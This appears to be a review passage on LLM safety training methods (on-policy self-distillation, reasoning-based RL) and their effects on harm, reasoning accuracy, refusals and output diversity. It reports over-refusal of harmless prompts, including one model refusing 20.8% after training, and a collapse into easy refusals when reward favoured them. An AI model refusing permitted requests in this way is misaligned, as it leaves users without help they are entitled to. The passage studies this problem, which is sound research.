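Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that safety training lowers reasoning accuracy (the "safety tax") partly because it makes a model imitate fixed answers. The model has to learn every word of these answers, even if it wrote them itself, but only a few words determine whether it refuses.

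To find where in a reply a safety instruction most affects word choice, researchers compared a small model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here". The difference faded after about 30 tokens.

One method uses a copy of the model as a teacher. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer without any special instruction. The teacher is given the same text plus an instruction to be safe or, for harmless prompts, to be helpful. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so almost nothing changes where the two already agree. The researchers tried 30 safety instructions and chose the one that most often turned the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones.

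The table averages their results over five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It averages harmful answers over three tests, and reasoning accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The refusals are of harmless prompts from a set called WildBenign.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
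| Fixed answers from a larger model | 41% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Fixed answers from the model itself | 17% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| On-policy, with the instructed teacher | 12% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

On-policy training almost eliminated the safety tax and removed more harm than training on either kind of fixed answer. On average, it also led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than training on the model's own fixed answers. But Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of these prompts after on-policy training and only 7.6% after training on its own fixed answers. On-policy training also greatly increased over-refusal compared with the models before safety training, which had refused almost none of the harmless prompts.

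Fu and colleagues combine harm and refusals into a single safety score, which rose by 4 points compared with training on the model's own fixed answers. Such a score can improve even when over-refusal gets worse, as happened with Qwen3-1.7B.

The method might preserve variety better than ordinary fine-tuning, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one token that appears in a fixed answer. But the student would also inherit any narrowness that the instruction causes in the teacher, and the detoxification experiments showed that a safety instruction alone can reduce diversity.

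### Lighter fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about whether and how to answer. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1 in response to harmful prompts. They kept this stage short so that the model would explore different responses in the reinforcement learning that followed.

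In the second stage, a moderation tool scored answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1, and any answer below 0.1 got the full safety reward. For harmless prompts, a general reward model scored helpfulness. Because all answers below 0.1 got the same safety reward, the KL optimum should preserve their original proportions relative to one another.

When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, the replies became very short, and the model refused even harmless requests. A refusal earned as much reward as a thoughtful safe answer and was presumably easier to learn. Equal rewards also failed to preserve variety in practice when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to choose between two numbers.

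Mixing in harmless prompts prevented the collapse. Adding harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, and a larger share made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. The method gave a better balance between safety and refusal than fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. The model also adjusted the length of its reasoning to the request, averaging 290 tokens for requests for hate speech and 457 for requests for advice that might need a professional.

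Kim and colleagues attribute part of this success to greater diversity after the lighter fine-tuning. As evidence, they sampled eight answers to each harmless training prompt before reinforcement learning and scored them with a reward model. The last column below shows the best score minus the average.

| Fine-tuning | Average score | Best of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
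| Light (the version they chose) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heavy | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

The experiment uses the best score among a model's eight answers as a measure of diversity, by analogy with pass@k. But a model can have a high best score simply because all its answers are good. The chosen version also had the highest average, and its best answer stood out least from the rest, so its eight answers could have been nearly identical. Of the three versions, the one with the lightest fine-tuning had the worst balance between safety and refusal, so less training isn't always better. The experiment supports moderate fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that the benefit came from variety.

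### Fewer refusals with the same answer

A model can stop refusing and become narrower at the same time. Suppose a model refuses the question about chronic pain 30% of the time, leads with physiotherapy 30%, with non-opioid drugs 25% and with a careful account of opioids 15%. After new safety training, it never refuses, but it leads with physiotherapy 90% of the time, non-opioid drugs 8% and opioids 2%. Over-refusal has disappeared and harm hasn't changed, but the effective number of acceptable answers has fallen from 2.9 to 1.5. A patient who asks the general question is now less likely to hear about opioids, though one who asks about them specifically may be better off.

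The main results for Safe RLHF, safe-completions, SHARD and Fu and colleagues' on-policy method cover safety together with helpfulness, refusals or reasoning, but not output diversity. Kim and colleagues measured what they call diversity, but only through reward scores and only before the main stage of training. The best evidence on both safety and diversity still comes from two studies described earlier. Janiak and colleagues measured harm, false refusals and diversity in the same models, and Samuel and colleagues measured harm and diversity.

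Researchers could sometimes fill this gap without new experiments. OpenAI's researchers sampled four answers to every prompt but graded each one separately. Fu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem but reported only the average accuracy, though they could have calculated pass@8 from the same solutions. Both groups could count how many of the acceptable answers to each prompt differ in ways that matter to a user, before and after safety training.
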